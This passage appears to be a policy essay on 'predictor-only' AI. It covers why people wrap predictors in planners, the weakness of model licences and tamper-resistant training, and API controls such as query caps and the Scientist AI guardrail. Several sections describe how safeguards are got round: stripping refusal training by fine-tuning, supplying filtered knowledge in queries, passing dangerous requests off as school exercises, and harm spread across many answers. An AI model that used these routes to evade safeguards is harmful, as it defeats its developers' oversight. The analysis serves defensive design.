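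Still other harms require an agent stronger than its opponents. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are aligned with their developers' intentions, which the essay doesn't claim, they could use those months to give warning and prepare, limiting the danger of a takeover by an open-weight system. For a harm like that, the strongest agent may matter more than thousands of weaker ones.

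Independent action can also spread good ideas. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a flipside of the curse, in which a single state that learns to handle the alignment problem and shares its method is likely to see others adopt it. A predictor-only developer might hope for the same result if its design works. But its method would spread only to those who wanted a system without a planner, and people who wanted a system with one could still use a released predictor.

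### Objections to the curse

In large groups, the harmful step becomes almost certain only if the parties act naively on their own estimates, because rational parties who know about the curse would correct for it. In an example from the 2013 paper by Bostrom and colleagues, each party sees a green or a red light, and a green light correctly indicates a good step 75 per cent of the time. Suppose that red lights are just as reliable, and that good and bad steps are equally likely and matter equally. When a step is bad, at least one of five parties who always act on green will take it 76 per cent of the time. The parties do best if each acts on a green light only about three times in seven. The chance that someone takes a bad step then falls to 43 per cent, while the chance that someone takes a good one falls from 99.9 to 86 per cent. With fifteen parties, always acting on green raises the chance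 that someone takes a bad step to 99 per cent, but the best policy keeps it at about 43 per cent.

So if each party is rationally cautious, the risk doesn't grow with the size of the group, though plenty of it remains. This caution also requires each party to have a reasonable idea of how many others there are and how they will behave. Five developers might manage that, but somebody who downloads a model at home has no way to count the other people considering the same project, and may never have heard of the curse.

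A more troubling objection is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, lists Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear missile warning to be false. People already face strong pressure to conform, and Hornbein argues that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. He accepts that weapons technology calls for special caution, but thinks people in that field already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

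Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "it is not at all clear" that following the principle would have had a net positive effect historically. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. In the earlier version of the paper, they admitted that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. They reply that older societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by counteracting the deference. They add that successes may be easier to remember than failures.

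Neither side can settle this by counting famous cases. The better argument for treating AI differently is that some mistakes can't be undone. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* wrote that the curse may be good "until it suddenly isn't", and another replied that people in every age could have said the same. Both are right, which is a reason to apply conformity only to a few irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a predictor far beyond anything already available, and not to research in general.

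Conformity can also benefit those who conform. The 2013 paper gives the example of mafia bosses, whose cartel becomes stronger if each defers to the group. AI developers who agree to keep their models closed may reduce a real danger, but they also protect themselves from competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports the suspicion that developers became more secretive partly because their models were becoming valuable. An outsider would need some way to tell these motives apart.

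In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, who had written about oracle AI with Bostrom and Sandberg, accepted the argument but doubted that it mattered in most situations. He argued that societies have learned to manage many such problems, and that markets even benefit when overconfident entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless. Similarly, he thought a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. He expected the curse to matter where these protections are missing, which he thought most likely for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He gave future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

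That seems about right for predictors, and it means the strength of the curse depends on institutions that can change. Releasing a chatbot that tells bad jokes doesn't require a principle of conformity, but for a released predictor that can rank plans for making a pathogen, there is no equivalent of the later drug trials unless someone builds one.

### Why people would add a planner

The value of p in the formula depends largely on whether an agent is more useful than the predictor inside it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that it is, for two reasons.

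One reason to add a planner to a predictor is economic. People generally want a result, such as arriving at a destination, more than advice on how to get there. Requiring a person to approve each action also slows decisions. If approval takes half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast predictor can only double the overall speed. Human judgement may also stop improving the results. In chess matches between teams of people and computers, players at first improved on the computer's moves by choosing among its suggestions, but from around 2007 the humans' mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

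Gwern's other reason is that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves of human players. It then surpassed every human by playing against itself, which let it try positions that appeared in no human game. Gwern concludes that using only tools is a highly unstable equilibrium, because anyone who switches to agents gains both advantages.

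This second argument uses the word "agent" quite loosely. Gwern counts a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on as an action, but a system that only predicts can make that choice too. The Go example is stronger, though Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice, unlike most real-world problems.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that predictors can remain competitive up to a point. They expect a capable predictor to plan how it uses its own time and attention, while its training still rewards only prediction. For planning in the outside world, a user can ask it to predict what skilled people would do. Hubinger and colleagues think this could cover any task that a group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Beyond that level, the method fails because there is no human behaviour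 to predict. Asking the predictor to imitate a superhuman AI instead would bring back the danger the method is meant to avoid.

They argued partly that most of the computing in a language model's training went into learning to predict text, and that later fine-tuning mainly drew out abilities the model already had. That described the models of early 2023, but the argument is less reassuring after DeepSWE, where reinforcement learning added so much to an existing model's score. The added training may still have drawn out existing ability, but a developer that rules out such training gives up a good deal of performance unless careful prompting can recover the same gain.

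Even if Hubinger and colleagues are right, they have answered only Gwern's claim about intelligence. When a predictor is as intelligent as an agent, someone still has to read its answers and carry them out, and a user can save that person's time by writing a scaffold. If the predictor imitates skilled people, adding the scaffold produces the imitation loop, so the predictor remains competitive partly because it is easy to put in a scaffold.

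The predictor's own answers might encourage this. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone who asks a tool for the best plan that their resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may well involve letting it act. A system that returned only probabilities could have the same effect, even if it had no wish to be an agent. If a user asked it to score "a person carries out the plan" against "a program carries out the plan", an accurate score would often favour the program.

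Recent evidence on demand is thin. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, says that laboratories make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. This is plausible, but it is a campaigners' assertion rather than a measurement. What people do with released models is more informative. CFG reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of open-weight models whose safety training someone has deliberately removed. Some people clearly will alter a model against its developer's wishes when they can, though this doesn't show how many want a dangerous agent.

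*LLMs as a planning overhang* expects people to build agents even without a commercial reason, because machine learning researchers love making things. It also suggests that a long period of building only tools could make the first capable agents more powerful, since they could use every improvement in prediction and planning tools made before they arrived. The essay floats speeding up research on agents so that they appear before the tools improve too much. That would be a drastic response to a speculative danger, and it would give up the benefits of delay. The underlying point is harder to dismiss. WebDreamer's search helped only when the predictor was good enough, so a developer that improves its predictor also makes it more worthwhile for someone else to add a planner.

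## Open weights: what licences and built-in resistance can do after release

Once a developer publishes a predictor's weights, it cannot recall them or see how people use them. If it later finds a flaw in a safeguard, it can publish a repaired version, but anyone with the old one can keep running it.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes how Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting Llama, its family of language models. Meta gave up once copies had spread and some recipients had begun to contest the requests.

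A developer that releases a model's weights can control their later use only through steps it takes before release. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses and try to train the model so that some uses don't work.

### How a model licence works

Someone who owns the copyright in a program can forbid others to copy it, so they can also grant a licence that allows copying on condition that the user follows certain rules. A user who breaks the rules loses the permission, and any further copying infringes the copyright. Open-source software relies on this arrangement. Copyright binds everyone, so the owner doesn't need a signed agreement with the user.

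Model licences use the same form. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who passes on a copy to include a notice naming the licence, and requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. In principle, the conditions therefore apply to every copy.

The idea of writing ethical limits into such licences dates from 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) promoted it as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable". The resulting Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, include a version called OpenRAIL for models that anyone may use. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.

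Licences with use restrictions are still a minority. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that only about 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1 per cent had one with use restrictions, counting Llama's, and 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source licence.

### What current licences forbid

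Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for a list of harmful purposes, including violence, fraud, malware and the unlicensed practice of a profession. It also prohibits its use for military purposes or to operate critical infrastructure, transport or heavy machinery.

OpenRAIL licences work in much the same way. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbids using the model to give medical advice, for example. McDuff and colleagues run a website that assembles custom licences from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Among the 308 licences people made with it, the least popular clauses concerned activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine how a text generator could cause such harm, and they expect these clauses to become more common as AI moves into robots.

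Standard licence clauses don't seem to ban agents as such, and the Llama 3 policy has no such ban. Its clause on machinery limits what the model may operate, so an agent that books flights would be acceptable, but a human engineer who asked Llama when to open a dam's gates might breach it.

Two other clauses come closer. The policy for Llama 3.2, which Henderson and Lemley quote, forbids users to "enable functionality disabled by Meta". A predictor-only developer could copy that wording, but a planner it never built would be hard to describe as functionality it had disabled. Google's policy for its own AI services forbids automated decisions that damage people's rights in fields such as employment and health care without human supervision. This addresses the lack of a human supervisor, but only for certain decisions.

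Many leading open models have no use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues list the Mistral, Granite, Qwen and Phi families among them. The coding agents DeepSWE and SERA both started from a Qwen model, so their builders faced no such restrictions.

### Writing a "no planner" clause

A first attempt might read as follows:

> You may not use this model, or let others use it, in any system that compares possible actions by their predicted results and automatically carries out the one that best serves a goal.

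This covers search but not the imitation loop, which never compares anything, or a model fine-tuned to write good actions directly. To cover these, the clause would have to forbid any system that uses the model's output to act towards a goal without a person approving each action.

That version forbids too much. It covers the gardener's sprinkler, a spam filter, a bank's program that blocks a card when fraud looks likely, and even the guardrail in the Scientist AI design, which blocks answers automatically. The developer would have to write an exception for one of its own main intended uses, and outsiders would then argue that their systems are guardrails too.

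The phrase "a person approving each action" is also vague. Somebody who clicks "approve" 500 times an hour, about once every seven seconds, meets that condition without reading much. Requiring "meaningful" approval would leave a court to decide how many seconds are enough. Conversely, a consultant could ask the predictor a thousand questions, choose the best plan by hand and email it to a client, whose staff carry it out. No software agent is involved, but the result may be the same as if one were.

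It is also hard to define "this model" in a licence. A clause can cover fine-tuned versions, but a distilled model contains none of the original weights. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that restriction with Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley think courts are least likely to uphold terms that restrict competing models.

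A narrower clause would be easier to apply. For instance, the developer could forbid any automated system that transfers more than $10,000 without human approval. Henderson and Lemley think courts are most likely to enforce highly specific terms that have little to do with copying. But such terms would still allow nearly all planners. A predictor-only strategy is meant to avoid agents in general, so its developer has to choose between a clause that serves that purpose and one that a court could enforce.

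Either version needs an exception for research, because safety researchers have to build a wrapped predictor to find out how dangerous it is. Llama 3.2's terms contain no such exception, and Henderson and Lemley report complaints that terms like these discourage safety work.

### From breach to remedy

Suppose the developer settles on a wording, and somebody wraps the predictor in defiance of it. The developer now has to notice the breach, identify the person, have a valid legal claim, bring them before a court, and obtain an order before the harm happens. If each step succeeded 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 17 per cent of the time. (The 70 per cent is invented, and for a careful criminal the first two chances would be much lower.)

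McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence to these licences as "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect a licensed model in public code but are poor at identifying what the code uses it for. Marks hidden in a model or its outputs might one day help to trace it. A scaffold on a public website would be fairly easy to recognise by its loop, but a private one can't be scanned.

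Licence terms also tend to disappear when models are built into applications. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from training dataset to model to application. Licences written specifically for AI, such as Llama's and OpenRAIL, remained in place in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. In 77.9 per cent, a permissive licence, which allows almost anything, replaced them. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an AI-specific licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that use it and declare a licence do not declare an AI-specific one.

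These figures concern only licence labels, so they don't show that 314 developers used StarCoder for something forbidden. It's also debatable whether an application has to adopt the model's licence as its own. But anyone who builds on such an application sees no sign of the original restrictions. A scaffold is an application, so a "no planner" clause would often disappear when somebody adds the planner.

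Software could fix some of these licensing problems. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application removed restrictive clauses. The same team built a prototype checker that could resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a tool would help honest developers but could not stop anyone who chose to ignore it.

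Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models under different licences. The original developer may not know who downloads these copies, and the people who do may never have seen the original terms.

**Having a legal claim.** Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer owns any copyright in its weights under American law. Copyright protects human authorship, and the individual numbers come from an automated training process that developers steer only broadly. Compiled software is also a list of numbers, but copyright covers it because a compiler translates it from code that a person wrote. The weights are also purely functional, and copyright doesn't cover methods of operation. Without a copyright, the developer has no permission to withdraw, so the usual way to enforce an open licence fails.

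The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. A contract binds only the people who made it, so it doesn't bind someone who got the weights from a third party. The developer may lose even against the first downloader, because federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that amount to a private copyright. American courts disagree about which claims those are. Rules about harmful use are more likely to be enforceable than rules about copying, and Henderson and Lemley accept that some could be enforced against a user who really agreed to them. A "no planner" clause is a rule about use, which counts in its favour.

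Other laws offer little help. Since a 2021 US Supreme Court decision, a person who may lawfully access material doesn't commit computer hacking by using it in a forbidden way. The US Copyright Office also takes the view that getting around a model's safety training doesn't count as breaking a copyright lock.

Some of this argument is a prediction, since Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued anyone over its responsible-use terms. The later rulings about weights don't decide whether the developer has rights of its own in them. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes a Munich decision against OpenAI over song lyrics, which conflicts with a British ruling on whether a model can be an infringing copy of the works it was trained on. Both cases concern the rights of the people whose work was used in training.

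Courts do enforce licences for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues mention a court in Milan which held that breaking a particular open-source licence cancels the user's permission retroactively. A predictor's developer might therefore bundle the weights with code that it does own. A determined user could soon get around this, since the code that runs a model is usually simple to rewrite.

Some legal scholars would weaken the terms further. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that include voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are illegal than leave it to companies, whose terms nobody else votes on.

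To enforce a licence, a developer needs a court with authority over the user, and a judgment is worth little if the user has no money or is in a country that won't enforce it. Lawsuits also take months or years. A judge can order a company to withdraw a product, but damages can't undo harm such as an attack on a hospital.

### ChatBIT and Composer 2

Two known cases show how much a licence's effect depends on who uses the model. In November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool with possible military applications. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the army's Academy of Military Sciences, had modified Llama-13B to make a chatbot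 named ChatBIT. Meta's terms explicitly forbade military use.

The researchers had disclosed the breach themselves in a paper that June, which took care of the first two steps for Meta, but news outlets didn't report it until about five months later. Meta would then have had to enforce private terms against a foreign army's research academy, over a model that already existed. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Profit's reprint of the Reuters report, quotes William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, who saw no way to keep China out. The licence failed to prevent the modification, but the reports describe research and potential uses, so they don't show that any army relied on the result.

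In the same month, Meta changed its policy to allow US government agencies to use its models, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. A developer can remove a use restriction from its private licence whenever it wants.

The other case involved Cursor, a programming-tool company with customers and a reputation. In March 2026, it launched a coding model named Composer 2, and users noticed references in it to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model had gone into that base.

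Kimi K2.5's licence lets companies build commercial products on the model, but those with more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display its name prominently. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* says that Cursor exceeded this figure and that its interface didn't mention Kimi. Moonshot first raised concerns about a violation, but later confirmed that Cursor had authorised access through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor also publicly credited Kimi.

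The public pressure worked within days, without a lawsuit. But Cursor was easy to find, its product was on sale, and anyone could check whether a name appeared on a screen. Moonshot also asked only for credit. A demand that Cursor stop making coding agents would have threatened its business, giving it good reason to fight.

This fits Henderson and Lemley's argument for licences. To avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would win, a company may obey a term that might be unenforceable, and many people feel bound by contracts that no court would enforce. A "no planner" clause could therefore discourage established companies from adding planners, which matters if the worry is a large number of commercial agents. It would do much less to stop the few people who intend serious harm.

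### Training a model to resist changes

McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who can't track misuse will instead try to weaken their models in certain fields. Developers commonly build in protection by training a model to refuse harmful requests, but this protection is fragile. Anyone who has the weights can remove it, and Henderson and Lemley note that users sometimes do so by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose. Researchers removed it from one closed model for less than a dollar, using the fine-tuning service its owner sold.

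*Tamper-resistant training* prepares a model to resist such changes. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly fine-tunes the model towards a forbidden task. The developer's program then adjusts the weights to slow the attacker while preserving the model's ability to do permitted work. Henderson and four computer scientists demonstrated an early version in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). Their small language model could still classify people by profession, but was hard to retrain to classify them by gender. They claimed only that an attacker would need more resources, and accepted that someone with unlimited resources and full access can always break the safeguard.

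Further training has often undone later measures of this kind too, especially when it differed from the attacks the developer had rehearsed. The developer also can't strengthen a safeguard in copies people have already downloaded, while attackers can keep trying new methods for as long as anyone has the file.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. The paper found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

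Filtering probably lasts longer because it leaves less to recover. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, so an attacker only has to uncover it. If the knowledge was filtered out, the attacker has to find suitable documents and pay to train the model on them. This meaningfully delays the attacker, though a well-equipped laboratory could afford the training.

The same experiments showed an easier way around the filter, because the models could still use dangerous information when somebody included it in the query. Scaffolds routinely add information to queries, so a filtered predictor with a search tool may have access to much more of this information than the predictor alone.

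### Whether a developer could remove planning

Text about pathogens is a small and fairly recognisable part of what people write, but text about pursuing goals includes recipes, repair manuals, court records, business news and most novels. A filter that removed all the text about pursuing goals would leave too little to train a useful predictor. The rewriting step in the 2026 Scientist AI design records who said something but doesn't remove this text, so the model still learns how people get things done.

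Removing the ability to predict the results of actions would ruin the predictor for other purposes. It couldn't estimate whether a drug cures a disease or a repair keeps a bridge standing, and it couldn't serve as a guardrail. The outsider's scaffold compares the options, and no change to the training data can affect that scaffold.

A developer could try only to make the predictor hard to fine-tune into an agent, by treating "write commands for a tool" as the forbidden task in tamper-resistant training. If that worked, it would block or delay outsiders who need the predictor to write its own actions. But it wouldn't affect search, which leaves the predictor's weights unchanged and can get candidate actions from another open model.

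Filtering does more to limit what a wrapped predictor can do than to prevent the wrapping. A predictor that knows little about pathogens is a poor component for an agent that plans a biological attack, at least until somebody supplies the right documents. Filtering probably helps most against people with little training, who may not know which documents to look for or which to believe. It would not make the agent any worse at planning a fraud.

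A filtered predictor also makes a worse guardrail in a design like Scientist AI, because it may not recognise a dangerous request in the field removed from its training data. The developer could train two predictors, publish the filtered one, and keep the complete one on its own machines for guardrails and trusted scientists. Training two predictors of the same size would roughly double the training cost, but it would keep the more dangerous knowledge out of the published file. The developer would still have to decide who may query the complete predictor and which questions it should answer.

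## API access: usage policies, monitoring and refusal

A provider that serves a predictor from its own machines can decide who may connect, what form the answers take, how many queries each customer may send, what to log and when to end access. It would lose these controls if it published the weights. The provider can't control the planner, which still runs on the customer's side, but it can make the predictor slow, expensive or unreliable for a planner to use.

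The table sets out what each control does to the three methods of wrapping. Fine-tuning here means the provider's own fine-tuning service.

| Control | Imitation loop | Search | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may connect | Keeps out customers who fail the check | Same | Same, and the provider can choose not to sell the service |
| Form of answers | Hard to run if answers are only numbers | Coarse or missing scores hide the best action | The provider can refuse to train the model to write actions |
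| Number of queries | Limits how many actions the agent takes | Limits how many actions it can compare before taking one | Same as the imitation loop once training is over |
| Logs | Show a growing record and repeated requests for the next action | Show batches of nearly identical questions | Show the training examples themselves |
| End of access | Stops the agent until its owner finds another predictor | Same | The owner also loses the retrained copy |

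Query caps restrict search the most. Suppose a provider allows each customer 1,000 queries a day. An imitation loop needs one query per action, so it could finish twenty tasks of fifty steps each. A full three-step search with ten options per step needs 1,110 queries per move, so it couldn't choose even its first move that day. A search that drops weak plans early needs 70 and could make fourteen moves. But the same cap would stop a chemist from scoring 5,000 molecules in a day, and a predictor-only developer hopes to serve customers like her. The provider would have to decide which customers to exempt.

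A provider could also make its answers less precise, for example by rounding every probability to the nearest 10 per cent. A planner then couldn't tell an action with a 62 per cent chance of success from one with a 58 per cent chance. This would hinder the planner only a little, because the action with the highest rounded score is never more than ten percentage points worse than the best one. Rounding would be a much bigger problem for an engineer, because a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapse and one with a 4 per cent chance would both get a score of 0.

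Providers sometimes change the form of outputs for all their customers at once, a change that people running downloaded models don't face. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month as its top model, rejects requests that force it to answer with a tool call. This looks like a technical decision and doesn't prevent people from building agents, but anyone whose scaffold relied on forced tool calls would have to rewrite the scaffold.

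### The Scientist AI guardrail

A provider can also check each answer before releasing it, as the guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI does. If H is the harm that the designers have named, such as an attack that cuts off a city's power, the guardrail withholds an answer when

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and α is a threshold that the provider sets low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

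Suppose the threshold α is 0.7, which corresponds to doubling the odds of H. The guardrail withholds an answer that raises the chance of H from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, because the log-odds rise by 1.1. It releases an answer that raises the chance from 20 to 30 per cent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.54. The measure suits rare catastrophes, where tripling a tiny risk matters. A provider also concerned with common harms such as fraud would need a lower threshold for them.

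The rule counts only what an answer adds, so the result depends on what else the customer could do. Suppose an attacker who gets no answer has a 90 per cent chance of getting an equally good one from a rival's predictor. In the first example, abstaining then leaves the chance of H at 2.8 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds by only 0.07, so the guardrail allows it. Bengio and colleagues intend the rule to measure this marginal contribution, but a guardrail could therefore become more permissive as other developers release similar predictors. A provider that didn't want this could define H more narrowly, as an attack that uses the provider's own answers.

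An agent passes the check if its actions don't make H more likely. The gardener's program would pass, as would one that books flights or buys shares all day. The guardrail is fine for a developer worried about a particular disaster, but it does almost nothing for one that wants fewer agents in general.

Harm that builds up over many answers is harder to catch. The guardrail may consider earlier queries as context, but this is optional and requires the provider to keep logs. Without them, the guardrail would assess the hundredth question in a plan as if it were the first. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a provider could divide a total risk budget among the answers if it can establish how the risks of single answers combine. They leave the details, including when to reset the budget, to future work. If the increases in log-odds simply added up, a budget of 0.7 shared equally among 1,000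 answers would allow each one to raise the odds by 0.07 per cent. It's hard to imagine a predictor that could estimate the effects of its own answers so precisely.

The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If the gardener's program has opened the valve and the predictor then withholds an answer about whether to close it, the garden floods unless the program shuts the valve by default. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, but a provider can't do that analysis for an outside agent whose defaults it has never seen.

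Customers also write their own queries, and can describe a dangerous project as a school exercise. Scientist AI should treat such a description as evidence about the customer rather than as fact. That may be an advantage over an ordinary chat model, though the guarantee Bengio and colleagues give doesn't cover adversarial queries.

An API customer can't remove the guardrail, but it protects only while the provider runs it.

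A provider that objected to planners as such could define the harm as "a program acts on this answer without a person's approval". The guardrail would then have to detect planners, and its accuracy would be limited by the evidence in the query and the customer's history.

### Telling planners from other customers

A single planning query looks like an ordinary question. A doctor might ask how likely a patient is to recover on each of two drugs, and a program that prescribes automatically would send the same two queries. The program then compares the answers on a machine that the provider can't see.

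A developer can learn more from a long series of queries than from a single one. An imitation loop sends the same record again and again, a little longer each time, and a search sends batches of questions that differ only in the proposed action. But chemists screening compounds and insurers comparing storms also send batches. A program that shows the answers to a human manager may send exactly the same queries as one that acts on them.

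Detectors for rare behaviour also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1 per cent of a provider's accounts run forbidden planners, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those accounts and 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag 90 of the 100 that run forbidden planners and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, about 15 per cent, would be running forbidden planners.

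That share depends heavily on how common the offence is. If 10 per cent of accounts ran forbidden planners, two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be running them. If the provider were looking for users who intend serious harm, and they held one account in 10,000, fewer than one flagged account in 500 would be theirs.

TecAdmin repeats Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55 per cent fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than the model before it. If false alarms in the example fell by the same proportion, the share of flagged customers who are guilty would rise from 15 to 29 per cent, so most would still be innocent.

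The provider's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much it would harm an innocent customer. It could reasonably ask all 585 flagged customers what they are building. If it closed their accounts, it would lose 495 honest customers to remove 90 planners, and would still miss ten. Anthropic ran into this problem in January 2026, when, VentureBeat reported, its abuse filters automatically banned some users during a change to its subscription rules and it had to start reversing the bans.

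A provider that runs the scaffold itself has much more control. For example, Anthropic controls the speed limits and the sandbox (the isolated space in which the agent's commands run) in Claude Code's environment, so it can limit actions as well as answers. A predictor-only developer has given up this control, because every planner connected to its model belongs to somebody else.

### What usage policies forbid

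A usage policy avoids most of the legal weaknesses of a model licence, because the customer has agreed to it directly and the provider can stop answering queries without holding a copyright or going to court. The provider still has to define what the policy forbids, and a rule against adding planners is no easier to write for an API than for downloadable weights.

The rules behind the best-known enforcement cases protect the provider's business. Anthropic's commercial terms, which VentureBeat quotes, forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" or to train competing models, and from reverse engineering the services. In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Sources said that OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its models and test safety responses, so a rule against competitors can also restrict safety comparisons. In January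 2026, staff at Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost access to Claude in the programming tool Cursor. An xAI co-founder told colleagues that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors.

OpenAI has a similar rule. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service, which OpenAI describes as similar to xAI's own. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. Developers write such rules to stop customers from copying a model, which most people who write a scaffold have no interest in doing.

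Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies on agents have differed mainly in which plan covers their use. Anthropic's flat-rate subscriptions cover its own agents, while the owners of outside scaffolds pay for what they use. OpenAI was willing to let its subscribers use at least one outside scaffold. Google's rule on human supervision comes closer to limiting planners, but only for certain decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so neither could forbid planners in general without forbidding its own products.

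Read literally, the ban on competing products might cover anyone who builds a coding agent on Claude, since Anthropic sells one too. Anthropic sells access to the makers of such tools, so it plainly doesn't apply the ban that way. But a term this broad leaves a lot to the provider's discretion. A predictor-only developer could ban planners in equally broad terms and enforce the ban only when a planner worried it, though honest customers would then have trouble knowing what they were allowed to build.

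### Anthropic and outside scaffolds

From January to April 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of outside scaffolds with Claude subscriptions, though its purpose was not to stop others from adding planners.

In January, Anthropic blocked outside coding tools, including the popular open-source agent OpenCode, from running on its flat-rate consumer plans. Thariq Shihipar, who worked on Claude Code, said the main reason was stability. Unauthorised scaffolds caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose, and users often blamed the model for errors they met.

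Customers suspected that money mattered more. The top consumer plan cost $200 a month, and one user estimated that a month of heavy coding could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. An agent running overnight uses far more of a flat-rate plan than a person typing questions. Anthropic still allowed heavy automated use through the API, where customers pay per token, and through Claude Code.

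One provider's restriction gave OpenAI, a rival, a chance to win customers. OpenCode's creator soon announced that his company would work with OpenAI so that subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could use their plans inside OpenCode.

The second change came on 4 April, when Claude subscriptions stopped covering outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people used as a personal assistant. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Boris Cherny announced the change on X late the day before. OpenClaw users could still connect it to Claude if they paid through the API or a new pay-as-you-go system named "extra usage".

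In an email to customers, which a user reposted as *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, Anthropic said it was limiting these harnesses because they "put an outsized strain on our systems". The policy applied to all third-party harnesses, with enforcement starting with OpenClaw and extending to others soon afterwards. Subscriptions still covered Anthropic's own Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Anthropic also offered a one-time credit for extra usage, which was $200 for the Team plan in this email, and discounts of up to 30 per cent on usage bought in advance. Customers could put the credit towards running agents, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to prevent them.

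The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs increased by up to 50 times. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Paid access through the API remained available. By November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

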